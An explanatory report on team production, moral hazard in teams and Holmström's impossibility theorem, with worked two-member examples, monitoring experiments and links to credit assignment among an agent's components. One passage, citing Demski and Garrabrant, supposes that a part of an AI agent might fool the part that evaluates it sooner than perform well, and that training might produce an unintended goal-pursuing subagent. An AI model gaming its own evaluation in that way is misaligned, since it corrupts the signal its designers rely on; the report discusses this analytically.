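# Team production, moral hazard in teams, and credit assignment among the components of an agent

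## One result, many contributors: the problem and its terms

In team production, several inputs yield one output that is not the sum of separate outputs from each input. The standard example comes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who in 1972 described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Weighing the cargo at the end of the day shows how much the pair loaded, but not how much each man contributed, because they lifted it together. Their employer therefore lacks the figure he needs to pay each man for his own work, and a man who lifts a little less hard than he could may well get away with it.

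Alchian and Demsetz built a theory of the firm on the cost of measuring each member's contribution to a team's output. Ten years later, Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studied incentives in groups of workers and identified free riding as a problem that does not arise with a lone worker. Machine learning researchers face a related difficulty called credit assignment. When a program loses a game or a neural network gives a wrong answer, someone has to work out which of its many parts should change. A worker can slack, but it is far from obvious that a connection in a neural network can. This report therefore separates the question of whether anyone can know what a part contributed from the question of whether that part has a reason to hold back.

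### Effort, cost and surplus

In this literature, effort means anything a team member supplies at a cost to itself, such as work, attention or computation. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström warned against taking the word literally. His examples include a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive serving a board. In each case, the party paying for the service cannot observe it, and providing it is privately costly, at least beyond some base level. People will do that base level of work for nothing, so the incentive problem begins above it.

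*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's 1982 proof, defines the cost of an effort level as the smallest payment that would induce a team member to supply it. A member's payoff is pay minus this cost. Output is the money value of what the team produces. Surplus is output minus all members' costs, and efficient effort is the set of effort levels that maximizes surplus.

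Surplus is central because of a short argument by Border. An arrangement is efficient if no other arrangement would leave every member better off. If different efforts would produce a larger surplus, or if some of the output goes unclaimed, the team could switch to the better efforts, compensate each member for any change in his costs, and divide what remains equally. Everyone would gain, so the original arrangement was not efficient. Conversely, if surplus is at its maximum and the members receive all the output, the sum of their payoffs is as large as it can be, so no change could raise every member's payoff. How hard people should work therefore doesn't depend on how the money is divided. This conclusion assumes that payoff is pay minus cost, which leaves out dislike of risk. That omission matters a good deal once pay depends on a noisy measure of performance.

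### A two-member team in two versions

Two members choose efforts a₁ and a₂ and bear costs of a₁²/2 and a₂²/2, respectively. The versions differ only in how effort becomes output.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a₁ + a₂ | 2√(a₁a₂) |
| Efficient efforts | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output at those efforts | 2 | 2 |
| Surplus at those efforts | 1 | 1 |
| Output if one member then drops to zero | 1 | 0 |
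| Marginal product of member 1 | 1 | √(a₂/a₁) |

In version A, a little more effort adds output at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of a, so raising effort increases surplus until a = 1. Each member then bears a cost of ½, and surplus is 2 − 1 = 1. Efforts of 1 and 1 are also efficient in version B. The geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their ordinary average, so version B's output, 2√(a₁a₂), is never more than version A's, a₁ + a₂, and the two are equal when the efforts are equal. Version B therefore never yields more surplus than version A at the same efforts, and at efforts of 1 and 1 it yields the same surplus, which is the most version A can yield.

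Version A is separable: what one member's effort adds does not depend on the other's. Two people picking apples into a shared basket are a rough example. In version B, the marginal product of member 1, meaning the change in output from a small change in his effort with the other's held fixed, depends on his partner's effort. When member 1 supplies 1, his marginal product is 1 if his partner also supplies 1 and 2 if his partner supplies 4. If his partner supplies nothing, member 1's effort adds nothing. Only version B is team production in the strict sense, but in both versions an observer who sees only the total cannot tell how much effort each member supplied. An output of 2 could come from efforts of 1 and 1 in either version, but also from 1.5 and 0.5 in version A or 2 and 0.5 in version B.

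### Pay when only the total is visible

If only total output is visible, pay can depend only on that total, and a sharing rule specifies how much each member gets for each level of output. Border also requires budget balance, meaning that the members' pay must add up to exactly the output at every level. He allows negative pay, which amounts to a fine.

Once a rule is in place, the members are playing a game, because each one's payoff depends on both efforts. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of efforts from which neither member can gain by changing his own effort alone. Under a crude rule that gives member 1 the whole output, member 2 receives nothing whatever happens, so he supplies no effort. In version A, member 1 keeps everything his own effort adds, so he supplies an effort of 1, and surplus is ½, half of what is possible. In version B, his effort is useless without a partner, so he supplies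 nothing either, and surplus is zero.

Moral hazard is the incentive to supply too little effort when one's action is hidden and others bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, and Holmström's lecture gives the example of a householder who can take precautions against a break-in. A deductible gives him a reason to take them because it leaves him with part of the loss. In a team, colleagues bear part of the loss, as the insurer does. If two members split output equally, one who eases off bears only half of the lost output, which is enough to keep efforts below the efficient level.

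Holmström lists three cases in which a single worker's hidden effort does the employer no harm. The simplest is when there is no uncertainty. If output depends on effort alone, the employer can infer effort from output, and can pay a fixed wage when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when it falls short. With two members, the employer can't infer each one's effort from their total output, even without uncertainty. If output is 1.9 where 2 was due, the employer knows that somebody fell short but not who. Neither version of the example contains any randomness, so any problem in them comes from having two members and only one total.

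### Credit assignment

*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) defines credit assignment broadly enough to cover both firms and neural networks. Someone works on a task using a strategy made of interacting pieces, which may be rules, people or parts of a network. They receive feedback on how well the whole is doing, in the form of money, a reward signal or a measure of error. Demski describes credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements".

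He compares two ways of doing this. A firm can promote the people who do well and fire the incompetent, which requires judging each of them. Consumers choose between whole companies, and an ineffective company goes out of business with its good and bad employees together. Judging the whole avoids having to work out who did what, but it discards useful parts along with useless ones.

Judging the parts is hard because a learner sees only what its chosen action led to, not what another action would have led to. Demski observes that firms get around this with a working model of their own business. Managers can trace a fall in profit to weak sales or high production costs, and they can discount the effects of a recession, which are weak evidence about their strategy. This approach depends heavily on having such a model in the first place.

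The definition doesn't require the components to want anything, and an early case shows how much can go wrong even when they don't. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, collections of small rules that paid one another for services. Under one early payment scheme, the bucket brigade, rules that produced good outputs received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. This allowed parasites to flourish, because a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules while adding nothing itself. The behavior resembles a colleague's freeloading, but it can be explained without a motive. The scheme paid for the wrong thing, and rules that happened to collect the payment gained influence.

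### Contribution, measurement and incentive

Discussions of teams tend to conflate three questions: what a part contributes, whether anyone can measure that contribution, and whether the part would act differently under different pay. Any one of these can cause problems even when the other two don't.

A member's contribution can be ambiguous even when effort is observed and nobody shirks. Suppose that a camera records both efforts in version B, and that each member receives 1 for supplying one unit of effort and nothing for supplying less. Both supply the unit, and each is better off by ½. Output is 2, but there is no single answer to how much of it member 1 produced. Output would be zero without him, which suggests that he produced all of it. The same reasoning credits member 2 with all of it, so the two contributions add up to 4. Valuing each unit of effort at its marginal product instead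 gives 1 apiece. More data would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is over what "contribution" should mean.

In version A, measurement can fail even though the meaning of "contribution" is clear. Suppose two volunteers pick apples into one basket, and each supplies one unit of effort regardless of pay. Each volunteer's contribution is the apples he picked, but the basket doesn't show how many that was. This doesn't reduce the harvest, but it matters if someone wants to train the slower picker and can't tell who that is.

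In a different case, the two pickers have separate baskets, dislike effort, and no longer act out of goodwill. Their cooperative's bylaws divide the takings equally. Anyone can count what each has picked, but the equal split doesn't use that count. Each picker keeps only half of what he adds, so he works less.

The camera case also shows that an employer can sometimes solve the incentive problem by paying for effort, without determining what each member contributed. In practice, the two problems usually occur together. Before he was an economist, Holmström worked at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, where he had to collect data for a planning model that would guide investment. The factories could not easily supply good figures even with the best intentions, and disagreements were especially common where factories were interconnected. The managers also wanted to know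 which numbers would win their own plants more money. Holmström came to doubt the data for both technical and strategic reasons, and he recommended dropping the project. Better instruments would have helped with the technical doubts but would not have given managers a reason to report honestly.

### Components and subagents

Treating a single agent as a team, unlike treating a firm as one, needs a defence, and people have had several reasons for doing it. The simplest is that agents are physical things with parts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that traditional models of rational action separate the agent from its environment, so the agent never needs to reason about its own parts. In a companion essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they sketch an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track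 how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be easier for it than doing well. They concede that treating the two parts as agents with their own goals is not very realistic.

Economists studying self-control had reached a similar view. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) modelled a person as an organization so that they could apply agency theory, which deals with one party acting on behalf of another, to conflicts within that person.

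Another reason comes from preferences that no single ranking can describe. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines someone who will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each has a veto. Wentworth argues that some such committee can represent any preferences that are not circular. The committee need not correspond to anything inside the person, but he bets that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with one another.

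Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the idea to neural networks. They treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome that occurs. They then combine the distributions by a weighted geometric average. Every subagent can sometimes expect to do better under the combination than under its own distribution if there are three or more possible outcomes, but never if there are only two. The subagents have preferences, but the model includes no effort that they would prefer to avoid. It can therefore show when a coalition suits all its members, but not whether any of them would slack.

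A component is any part of a larger system, with or without preferences. A subagent is a component that has preferences and acts on them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a program that builds houses. The program might search through ways of making stairs, or it might start up a part that cares about stairs. Credit assignment arises in both cases, since a bad house may or may not be the fault of the staircase. Moral hazard can arise only with the part that cares about stairs, and only if that part also finds effort costly. Otherwise it has no reason to hold back, and it might work as hard as it can and build too many staircases.

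Designers do not always decide whether a part of a system is a subagent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a rich enough space of programs may select one that itself pursues a goal, even if nobody intended it. Finding out whether a given part of a trained system is a subagent therefore requires examining the system.

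## Monitoring and the residual claimant: Alchian and Demsetz's theory of the firm

Alchian and Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) is about teams of people who like leisure as well as money, so every component in their theory is a subagent. They start from the premise that any economic organization has to find out how productive each input is and pay its owner accordingly. They call both tasks metering, since the word can mean measuring a quantity or controlling its flow. Nobody would have a reason to produce if pay had nothing to do with productivity, and paying the most productive people the least would invite sabotage.

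Markets often do both tasks easily. A farmer who sells 10 percent more wheat at the going price takes in 10 percent more money, and nobody has to watch him work. Two men loading a truck have no separate products to sell, so the market can price only their joint work.

### Team production as a cross-partial derivative

Alchian and Demsetz define team production as production in which ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, where Z is output and X₁ and X₂ are inputs. This means that the output gained from a little more of one input depends on how much of the other there is.

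In version A of the two-member example, member 1's marginal product is always 1, so the cross-partial derivative is zero. In version B, his marginal product is √(a₂/a₁), and its derivative with respect to a₂ is 1/(2√(a₁a₂)), which is positive whenever both members work. When both efforts equal 1, this derivative is ½, so if the partner raises his effort by 0.1, member 1's marginal product rises by about 0.05.

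People choose team production when the extra output, compared with working separately, covers the cost of organizing and disciplining the team. Much of that cost comes from metering, which means measuring what each input contributes.

### Shirking, and why competition does not cure it

A man who works alone loses earnings when he rests, so he rests only when it is worth the loss to him. In a team, he bears the full loss only if someone traces the shortfall to him. Alchian and Demsetz argue that if tracing took no time or attention, nobody could shift that loss onto his colleagues, and nobody would shirk. Because tracing does take time and attention, some shirking goes undetected.

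Suppose the two members split output equally. In both versions, each can settle on an effort of ½. At that level, his half of the output added by a little more effort equals the cost of that effort to him. In version B, they can also get stuck at zero effort. When each chooses ½, output is 1, each member's payoff is ½ − ⅛ = 0.375, and surplus is 0.75 when it could have been 1.

Alchian and Demsetz doubt that competition from outsiders could fully control slacking in a team without a boss. An outsider could offer to replace a slacking member for a smaller share, but he would have to know which member was slacking, and if he could tell, the existing members probably could too. Once inside, he would also face the same temptation to slack, because he would bear less than the whole loss from it.

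In Version A, for example, a member with a share s of output supplies an effort of s. If an outsider wins a place by accepting 40 percent of output instead of his predecessor's 50 percent, he supplies an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5. His partner's share rises to 60 percent and the partner's effort rises to 0.6, so output stays at 1, but surplus falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

### A monitor who keeps what is left

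The team could have one person specialize in monitoring the rest. In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, the monitor watches for shirking, gives instructions, estimates what each input is worth and sets its pay. But he may shirk too, and so may anyone hired to watch him. Their solution is to make him the residual claimant. The other members receive agreed payments and he keeps whatever remains, so his own income falls if he monitors carelessly.

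Paying the members may leave no residual. In his dissertation, *Experiments on the Fragility of Cooperation and Mechanisms to Overcome this Problem*, Große (2011) objects that Alchian and Demsetz pay every member his marginal product without explaining where the residual comes from. The objection is fair in the two-member example, because at efficient efforts each member's marginal product is 1 and output is 2, so paying both members in full leaves nothing.

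Alchian and Demsetz write, however, that the monitor earns his residual by reducing shirking, and that can work if members accept slightly less than their marginal products. To draw the two members away from their equal split, a monitor has to pay each at least 0.875 for a unit of effort, which covers the effort's cost of 0.5 and matches the net 0.375 he was getting before. Paying both takes 1.75 and leaves 0.25, exactly the surplus previously lost to shirking. The cost of monitoring has to come out of that 0.25. If monitoring costs more, the pair would do better to keep the equal split and accept some shirking.

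The residual claim also gives the monitor a reason to lie. If he alone sees the efforts, he can falsely claim that a member fell short and keep that member's 0.875. The member can quit, which limits this cheating but does not rule it out.

Watching would have little effect if the monitor had to renegotiate with everyone in order to change one person's terms. Alchian and Demsetz therefore define the owner of what they call the classical firm by a bundle of five rights:

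1. to be the residual claimant;
2. to observe what the inputs do;
3. to be the one party common to all the contracts with input owners;
4. to change the membership of the team;
5. to sell these rights.

The right to sell gives an owner a reason to care about earnings that will arrive after he has gone.

### Dock workers and lawyers

Alchian and Demsetz give two conditions for such a firm to arise. First, teamwork must raise productivity while making each member's marginal product costly to measure directly. Second, estimating those marginal products by observing or specifying what members do must be economical. If only the first condition holds, the team has a shirking problem that a monitor cannot solve cheaply.

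When loaders lift a crate together, nobody can measure each man's share of the work. But a foreman can see how quickly each man moves on to the next crate, how many cigarette breaks he takes, and whether the crate tilts toward his side. These observations are good, though indirect, evidence of output, because in this job the foreman can make a fair guess at what a man contributed from what he did. The foreman can also direct the loading in detail without lifting anything himself.

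A lawyer preparing a case is much harder to supervise. Watching him read reveals little about what he is thinking, and a monitor who wanted to direct the work in detail would have to prepare much of the case himself. Metering then takes nearly as much effort as the work itself. Alchian and Demsetz expect such professionals to have more freedom in how they work and to share profits, at least in small groups. A partner's share of the loss from his own slacking shrinks as the group grows, from half with two equal partners to a twentieth with 20.

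### If one person owns all the inputs

For Alchian and Demsetz, a problem of organization arises when production uses several inputs, the output is non-separable, and the inputs do not all belong to one person. They spend little time on why ownership is usually divided. Slavery is illegal, a person who dislikes risk may not want to borrow enough to buy all the inputs, and buying an asset for short-term use and then reselling it can cost more than renting it.

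Suppose that a farmer owns her land, fertilizer and pump, and does all the work herself. Fertilizer does more for a well-watered crop, so this is team production, and she may not know how much of the harvest she owes to the pump. Not knowing could lose her money when she decides whether to buy a bigger one. But fertilizer cannot shirk, and if she takes an afternoon off, she bears the whole loss. She has nobody to pay, dismiss or bargain with, so the residual claim serves no purpose. The only part of the 1972 theory that still applies is the measuring, which she can do by experiment, for example by watering one strip of the field less than the others.

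Ownership solves the farmer's incentive problem only because her other inputs have no interests of their own. Slaveholders legally owned the labor of the people they enslaved, but those people bore the exhaustion and had every reason to hold back, so slaveholders employed overseers. The condition about ownership therefore covers both whether different parties have claims on the output and whether any input chooses its own effort and bears the burden of it. These go together among free people, but they need not inside an artificial agent. A company can own every component of a program and still face shirking if one of them is a subagent that finds effort burdensome. If none of them is, the company, like the farmer, has only the problem of credit assignment.

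### Must the monitor hold the residual?

Workers sometimes hire their own monitor. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* recounts the economist Steven Cheung's favorite example, from China before the communist regime. Large groups of men walked along the shore towing riverboats, and they had agreed to have a man hired to whip them. If workers can employ the monitor and keep what is left after paying him, it's unclear why he should be the residual claimant.

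Alchian and Demsetz rely here on what they call an auxiliary assumption, that sharing the residual among all the members would lose more through careless monitoring than it would gain through the members' own greater effort. The reasoning is that a boat puller with a twentieth of the takings gets only a twentieth of the benefit from making sure the overseer does his job well. This is plausible for a large team, but it depends on how hard the monitor is to check, and the pullers could presumably tell easily whether the overseer was using the whip.

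Large corporations fit the theory less easily, because shareholders hold the residual claim while salaried managers supervise. Alchian and Demsetz reply that shareholders' votes can gather temporarily in a few hands and displace bad managers, which they call "a transient resurgence of the classical firm" (quoted in Große). They thereby concede that the monitor and the residual claimant are different people most of the time.

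Later theorists have proposed other ways to motivate a monitor. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designs a contract that works even when the monitor's observations are private and costly. The principal occasionally and secretly asks a worker to shirk, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. A monitor who never looks cannot tell when this has happened. Holmström instead gave the owner a role that does not require monitoring.

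The residual may also be worth less than it seems to someone who lacks control. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Hart, 1988) describes an outsider who owns a machine and promises its operator the entire profit. If no contract can cover every use of the machine, the owner can use his control to take part of the return, which weakens the operator's incentive to put effort into the machine. This counts against treating the residual claim alone as ownership, but less against Alchian and Demsetz's whole bundle of rights.

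### Is the firm really without authority?

Alchian and Demsetz argue that an employer has only the powers an ordinary customer has. An employer can fire or sue an employee, just as a customer can stop buying from his grocer or sue him over faulty goods. On their view, telling an employee to type a letter instead of filing a document is like telling the grocer to sell you tuna instead of bread.

One reply is that the law treats the two relationships differently. Hart cites the economist Scott Masten's argument that an employee owes his employer loyalty and must disclose relevant information in ways that an independent contractor does not.

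Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, distinguish an owner's power to fire from a customer's. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest along with the equipment, whereas a customer who dislikes the cashier can only leave the whole shop. They use a yacht to show why this matters. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else, and he can use the skill only aboard this yacht. The parties can't contract in advance, so they will bargain over the 240 afterward. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree, so the chef expects a third, or 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, he and the chef can replace the skipper, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns it.

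The power to exclude one person at a time therefore changes what people do before anybody gives an order. It is close to the fourth right on Alchian and Demsetz's list, and Hart and Moore credit them with the idea that a boss can shut employees out. The grocer comparison overstates their case, but it is still right that an employer's power comes from his place at the center of the contracts and not from any further right to command.

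### Hidden contributions without team production

Alchian and Demsetz point out that a person's contribution can be hard to measure even without team production. Their example is a farmer who grows wheat alone. A buyer can easily measure the quantity, but the quality varies in subtle ways that depend on how the farmer grew it, so the buyer would learn more by watching the farmer than by inspecting the grain. He might take over the farm, but he might just as well post an inspector there under a contract, as people building a house pay an architect to supervise the builder. Alchian and Demsetz conjecture that firms are the particular response to team production and that other costs of policing lead to other contracts, though they say they might revise this view.

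Version A also shows that the cross-partial derivative is not what hides effort, since the efforts there simply add up and a shared total still conceals them. The derivative matters because it affects how much output is lost when people work separately so that each person's effort can be seen. Apple pickers can each fill their own basket and pick almost as much, but two men who each lift alone so that the employer can see what each can do may not get the crate off the ground.

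### A laboratory test

Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011), in *Monitoring in Teams*, tested whether teams need a central claimant to pay for monitoring. Students at the University of Erfurt played in groups of five team members and one observer, and each group stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every member had 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a team project, which tripled them. Without monitoring, the members shared the proceeds equally. Each token then returned only 3/5 = 0.6 tokens to its contributor, so a purely selfish member would contribute nothing.

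Once a group had bought enough units of monitoring (two in some groups, four in others), it divided half of the proceeds in proportion to contributions, and a token returned 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 to its contributor. With five units, it divided all of the proceeds that way, and a token returned 3. Under peer monitoring, each member could buy one unit for one token, while under observer monitoring, the observer bought the units and took 25 percent of the proceeds.

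A team that monitored itself could earn 29 or 30 tokens per member, compared with 22.5 under an observer and 10 if nobody contributed or monitored. But self-monitoring had its own free-rider problem, because a member gained from buying a unit only if it took the group over the threshold. After five rounds without monitoring and five under each arrangement, the members voted on which to use, then voted again after every five rounds.

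The observer differed from Alchian and Demsetz's owner. He received a fixed share, could not dismiss anyone, and needed no skill at monitoring, since the computer already recorded every contribution. Output was also a plain sum, as in version A. The experiment therefore tests whether members will pay for monitoring when everyone benefits from it.

They mostly did. Without monitoring, average contributions fell from 5.5 tokens at first to 3 by the fifth round. When the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn, members bought enough monitoring in 95 percent of cases, while observers did so in only 82.5 percent. Groups chose the observer in only one of 72 votes. Many members seem to have bought a unit every round, which was slightly wasteful but guarded against having too little monitoring.

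The observer became more popular when self-monitoring cost more. In six further groups, members paid three tokens for a unit of monitoring while the observer still paid one, and the observer won 61 percent of the 18 votes. Five units still cost a team only 15 tokens, far less than the 37.5 that an observer took from a fully contributing team. The groups that kept monitoring themselves reached an adequate level of monitoring in almost 90 percent of rounds and earned more than those that hired the observer.

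The 2008 draft of the paper by Grosse and colleagues describes a version in which no member could ever gain by buying a unit of monitoring himself. Members monitored one another anyway at first, and only one of eight groups chose the observer in the first vote. Peer monitoring then declined, and four groups chose him in the second vote and five in the third. Alchian and Demsetz's theory predicts this pattern, but producing it took carefully chosen parameters, and slight changes to them removed the underlying free-rider problem. Grosse and colleagues also cite evidence that worker-owned and profit-sharing firms tend to get more effort than average with fewer supervisors. They suggest that something other than free riding on monitoring may explain why workers so seldom hold the residual.

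## Why no full division of output gives efficient effort: Holmström's theorem

In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, a team without a boss underperforms because tracing a shortfall to the person responsible takes time and attention. In a 1982 paper, Holmström studied teams that see only their total output and so cannot trace a shortfall at all. He proved that if such a team divides its whole output among its members, no division will lead them all to supply efficient effort.

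Under an equal split, the two members of the running example settle on efforts of ½, with an output of 1 and a surplus of ¾ instead of the efficient 1. Version A, where output is a₁ + a₂, shows why they don't stay at the efficient efforts of 1 and 1, where each has a payoff of 0.5. If member 1 cuts his effort to ½, output falls to 1.5 and his pay falls to 0.75, but his cost falls to 0.125. His payoff rises to 0.625, while his partner's falls to 0.25. The partner has the same reason to cut his effort, and once he does, each gets 0.375. Both would prefer efforts of 1 and 1, but a member who returned to 1 alone would get only 0.25.

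### How the loss grows with the size of the team

Suppose version A has n members who split output equally. Each keeps 1/n of what his effort adds, so he supplies effort 1/n. Total output is n × 1/n = 1, total cost is 1/(2n), and surplus is 1 − 1/(2n). At the efficient effort of 1 each, output would be n, total cost n/2, and surplus n/2. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) also finds a profit of n/2 for a firm that gets efficient effort from n workers in a similar model.

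| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Surplus | Efficient surplus | Percentage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 | 2 |

Ten apple pickers who share a basket equally pick no more in total than one picker who keeps his own apples. Dividing the basket unequally doesn't raise the total, because each picker's effort equals his share and the shares add up to 1.

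Instead of using fixed percentages, a team could pay bonuses for reaching a target, fine people when output is low, or divide a small output differently from a large one. Holmström's theorem covers all such rules.

### The theorem

Border states the theorem for a team of n > 1 members. Each member i chooses an effort aᵢ ≥ 0 at a cost of vᵢ(aᵢ), and the efforts together yield output x(a). The output and cost functions are all continuous, differentiable and strictly increasing. Output is concave, so there are no increasing returns to effort, and each member's cost is convex. The theorem also assumes that some set of efforts a*, all above zero, maximizes surplus, and that this surplus is positive.

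Under these assumptions, no sharing rule that satisfies s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x at every output x has a* as a Nash equilibrium. Under any such rule, at least one member gains by choosing a different effort when everyone else supplies efficient effort.

The theorem assumes that every member's efficient effort is above zero. If this were true of only one member, the team could get efficient effort by giving him the whole output, and the others would do no work. The theorem also allows negative pay, so it does not depend on members being too poor to pay fines.

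### A short argument for smooth rules

A member's marginal share, sᵢ′(x), is the fraction of a small increase in output that he receives. When he works a little harder, he gains his marginal share times his marginal product, so he stops where this gain equals his marginal cost. But surplus is highest where his whole marginal product equals his marginal cost. Both conditions can hold only if his marginal share is 1.

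The same goes for every other member. Each must therefore receive the whole of any small increase in output and bear the whole of any small decrease. But the members' pay adds up to output, so their marginal shares add up to 1, and the shares can't each be 1 unless the team has only one member.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because a marginal share exists only where the rule is smooth, and a team might choose a rule with a jump at the efficient output. Suppose that in version A each member gets half of any output of 2 or more, but member 2 gets everything if output is lower. Member 1 then keeps working, since he gets nothing if he slackens. But member 2 can cut his effort to 0.99 and collect the whole 1.99. Any money taken from one member has to go to the other, who then has a reason to cause the shortfall.

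### A proof for every rule

*Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros 1989) proves the impossibility for this same two-member team, and one example shows why it holds. Suppose output is 1.9 instead of 2. Either member could have caused this by cutting his effort from 1 to 0.9, saving himself 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. To deter both members, each one's pay must be at least 0.095 lower at an output of 1.9 than at 2. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19, but it can fall only by as much as output does, which is 0.1. So under any rule that fully divides output, at least one member gains by reducing his effort.

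Border's proof extends this reasoning to any number of members with different costs. Let x* be the efficient output and ε a small drop in it.

1. Each member j has some lower effort aⱼ(ε) that would bring output down to x* − ε if everyone else supplied efficient effort. Choosing it would save him cⱼ(ε) = vⱼ(aⱼ*) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).
2. If the efficient efforts are an equilibrium, no member's saving exceeds his loss of pay, so sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ cⱼ(ε). Output is x* − ε whoever slackened, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to deter him.
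3. Add up these inequalities. Because the members receive exactly the output, their total loss of pay is ε, so ε ≥ c₁(ε) + … + cₙ(ε).
4. At efficient efforts, each member's marginal cost equals his marginal product. A member who lowers output by a tiny amount therefore saves almost exactly that amount, and cⱼ(ε)/ε approaches 1 as ε shrinks.
5. Dividing the inequality in step 3 by ε and letting ε shrink gives 1 ≥ n, which is false for any team of two or more.

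The proof takes derivatives of output and cost but never of the sharing rule, so jumps and corners in the rule make no difference.

The inequality in step 3 must hold for large drops in output as well as small ones, and it leads to a necessary and sufficient condition for a team to divide its whole output and still get efficient effort. Legros and Matthews (1993) found this condition in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, and Miller (1997) restates it in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*. For any output y, we find the effort with which each member, acting alone, would have brought output to y. The condition is that y minus the total cost of these efforts never exceeds the efficient surplus.

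In version A, an output of 1.9 gives 1.9 − 0.405 − 0.405 = 1.09, which is more than the efficient surplus of 1, so the team fails the test. Miller notes that most well-behaved economic models fail it too. When output and cost are smooth, a team always fails the test at some output below the efficient one.

If the members are identical, the test is equivalent to asking whether an equal split works. In step 3, the drop in output has to cover n equal savings, that is, each member's 1/n share of the drop has to cover his own saving. If an equal split fails for identical members, no other division can achieve full efficiency either.

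### What each premise does

Step 2 uses the premise that pay depends on output alone. If the team had any evidence of who shirked, it could move money from him to the others without changing the total. Miller shows that in a team of three or more, full division can give efficient effort if just one member sees what at least one other member does and reports on it. With only two members, the report doesn't help, because the money taken from a partner who shirks has to go to the member who reports him. That member could then shirk himself and blame his partner.

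Step 3 relies on full division to fix the total loss of pay at ε, and full division has to hold at every output, including outputs that never occur if everyone works as they should. Suppose each of two members receives the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each then has a marginal share of 1 and is willing to supply an effort of 1, and at an output of 2 their pay adds up to exactly 2. But if output were 1.9, they would receive 0.9 each and leave 0.1 unclaimed, and if it were 2.1, their pay would exceed output by 0.1, which somebody else would have to provide. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* uses rules of this type to get efficient effort, which is possible there because a firm outside the team takes what is left over.

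Step 4 requires that a member can reduce his effort by a tiny amount, which continuous effort allows. Suppose instead that each member in version A can choose only 0 or 1. A member who stops working now lowers output by a whole unit and saves ½. The two members' savings add up to exactly that drop, so an equal split is just enough to sustain effort, since a member whose partner works has a payoff of ½ whether he works or not. In version B, where output is 2√(a₁a₂), the equal split gives each member a strict incentive to work if his partner does, because stopping would lose him 1 in pay and save only ½. Legros and Matthews found that teams with finitely many effort levels can typically reach full efficiency. With few possible efforts, slacking by different members will usually lead to different totals, so output can help identify who was responsible.

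Excluding noise makes the theorem more striking, because members can't blame a shortfall on bad luck. It also ensures that different members can produce exactly the same shortfall. Adding random noise to the total in version A would not remove the problem, because each member's expected pay would still depend only on the sum of the efforts, and the proof would apply to expected pay. Noise can help, however, when slacking by different members changes the probabilities of the possible outputs in different ways. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, credit Williams and Radner with first showing that a team can use these differences to get efficient effort while still dividing all of its output. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, worked out exactly when this is possible.

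The theorem covers a single period, so a member who slacks today faces no consequences later. Repetition can change this, but doesn't always. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) describe a team that works together repeatedly and can reach full efficiency if its members care about the distant future as much as the present. If they discount the future even slightly, every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least some fixed amount.

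The last step of the proof, 1 ≥ n, is a contradiction only when the team has more than one member. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström points out that an employer can rent the technology for a fixed sum to a single worker who doesn't mind risk. The worker then supplies efficient effort because he keeps everything he adds, which two workers sharing one output can't both do.

The theorem also assumes that members value money at a constant rate. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that the result can fail if they dislike risk. Such a team can respond to a shortfall by holding a lottery over who gets the money. The lottery makes everyone worse off in advance without destroying any output, so the total deterrent can exceed the drop in output. The scheme works if members are sufficiently averse to risk or have enough to lose.

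### Team production is not one of the premises

The proof works whether or not one member's marginal product depends on another's effort. The argument for an output of 1.9 used version A, in which the efforts add up. In version B, a member whose partner supplies 1 can bring output down to 1.9 by cutting his own effort to 0.9025, which saves him about 0.093. To deter both members, total pay would have to fall by about 0.185, but again it falls by only 0.1, the same as output. Border's assumptions require output to be strictly increasing in each member's effort, which fails in version B when a partner supplies nothing. The proof still applies because it only considers one member reducing his effort while the others supply efficient effort.

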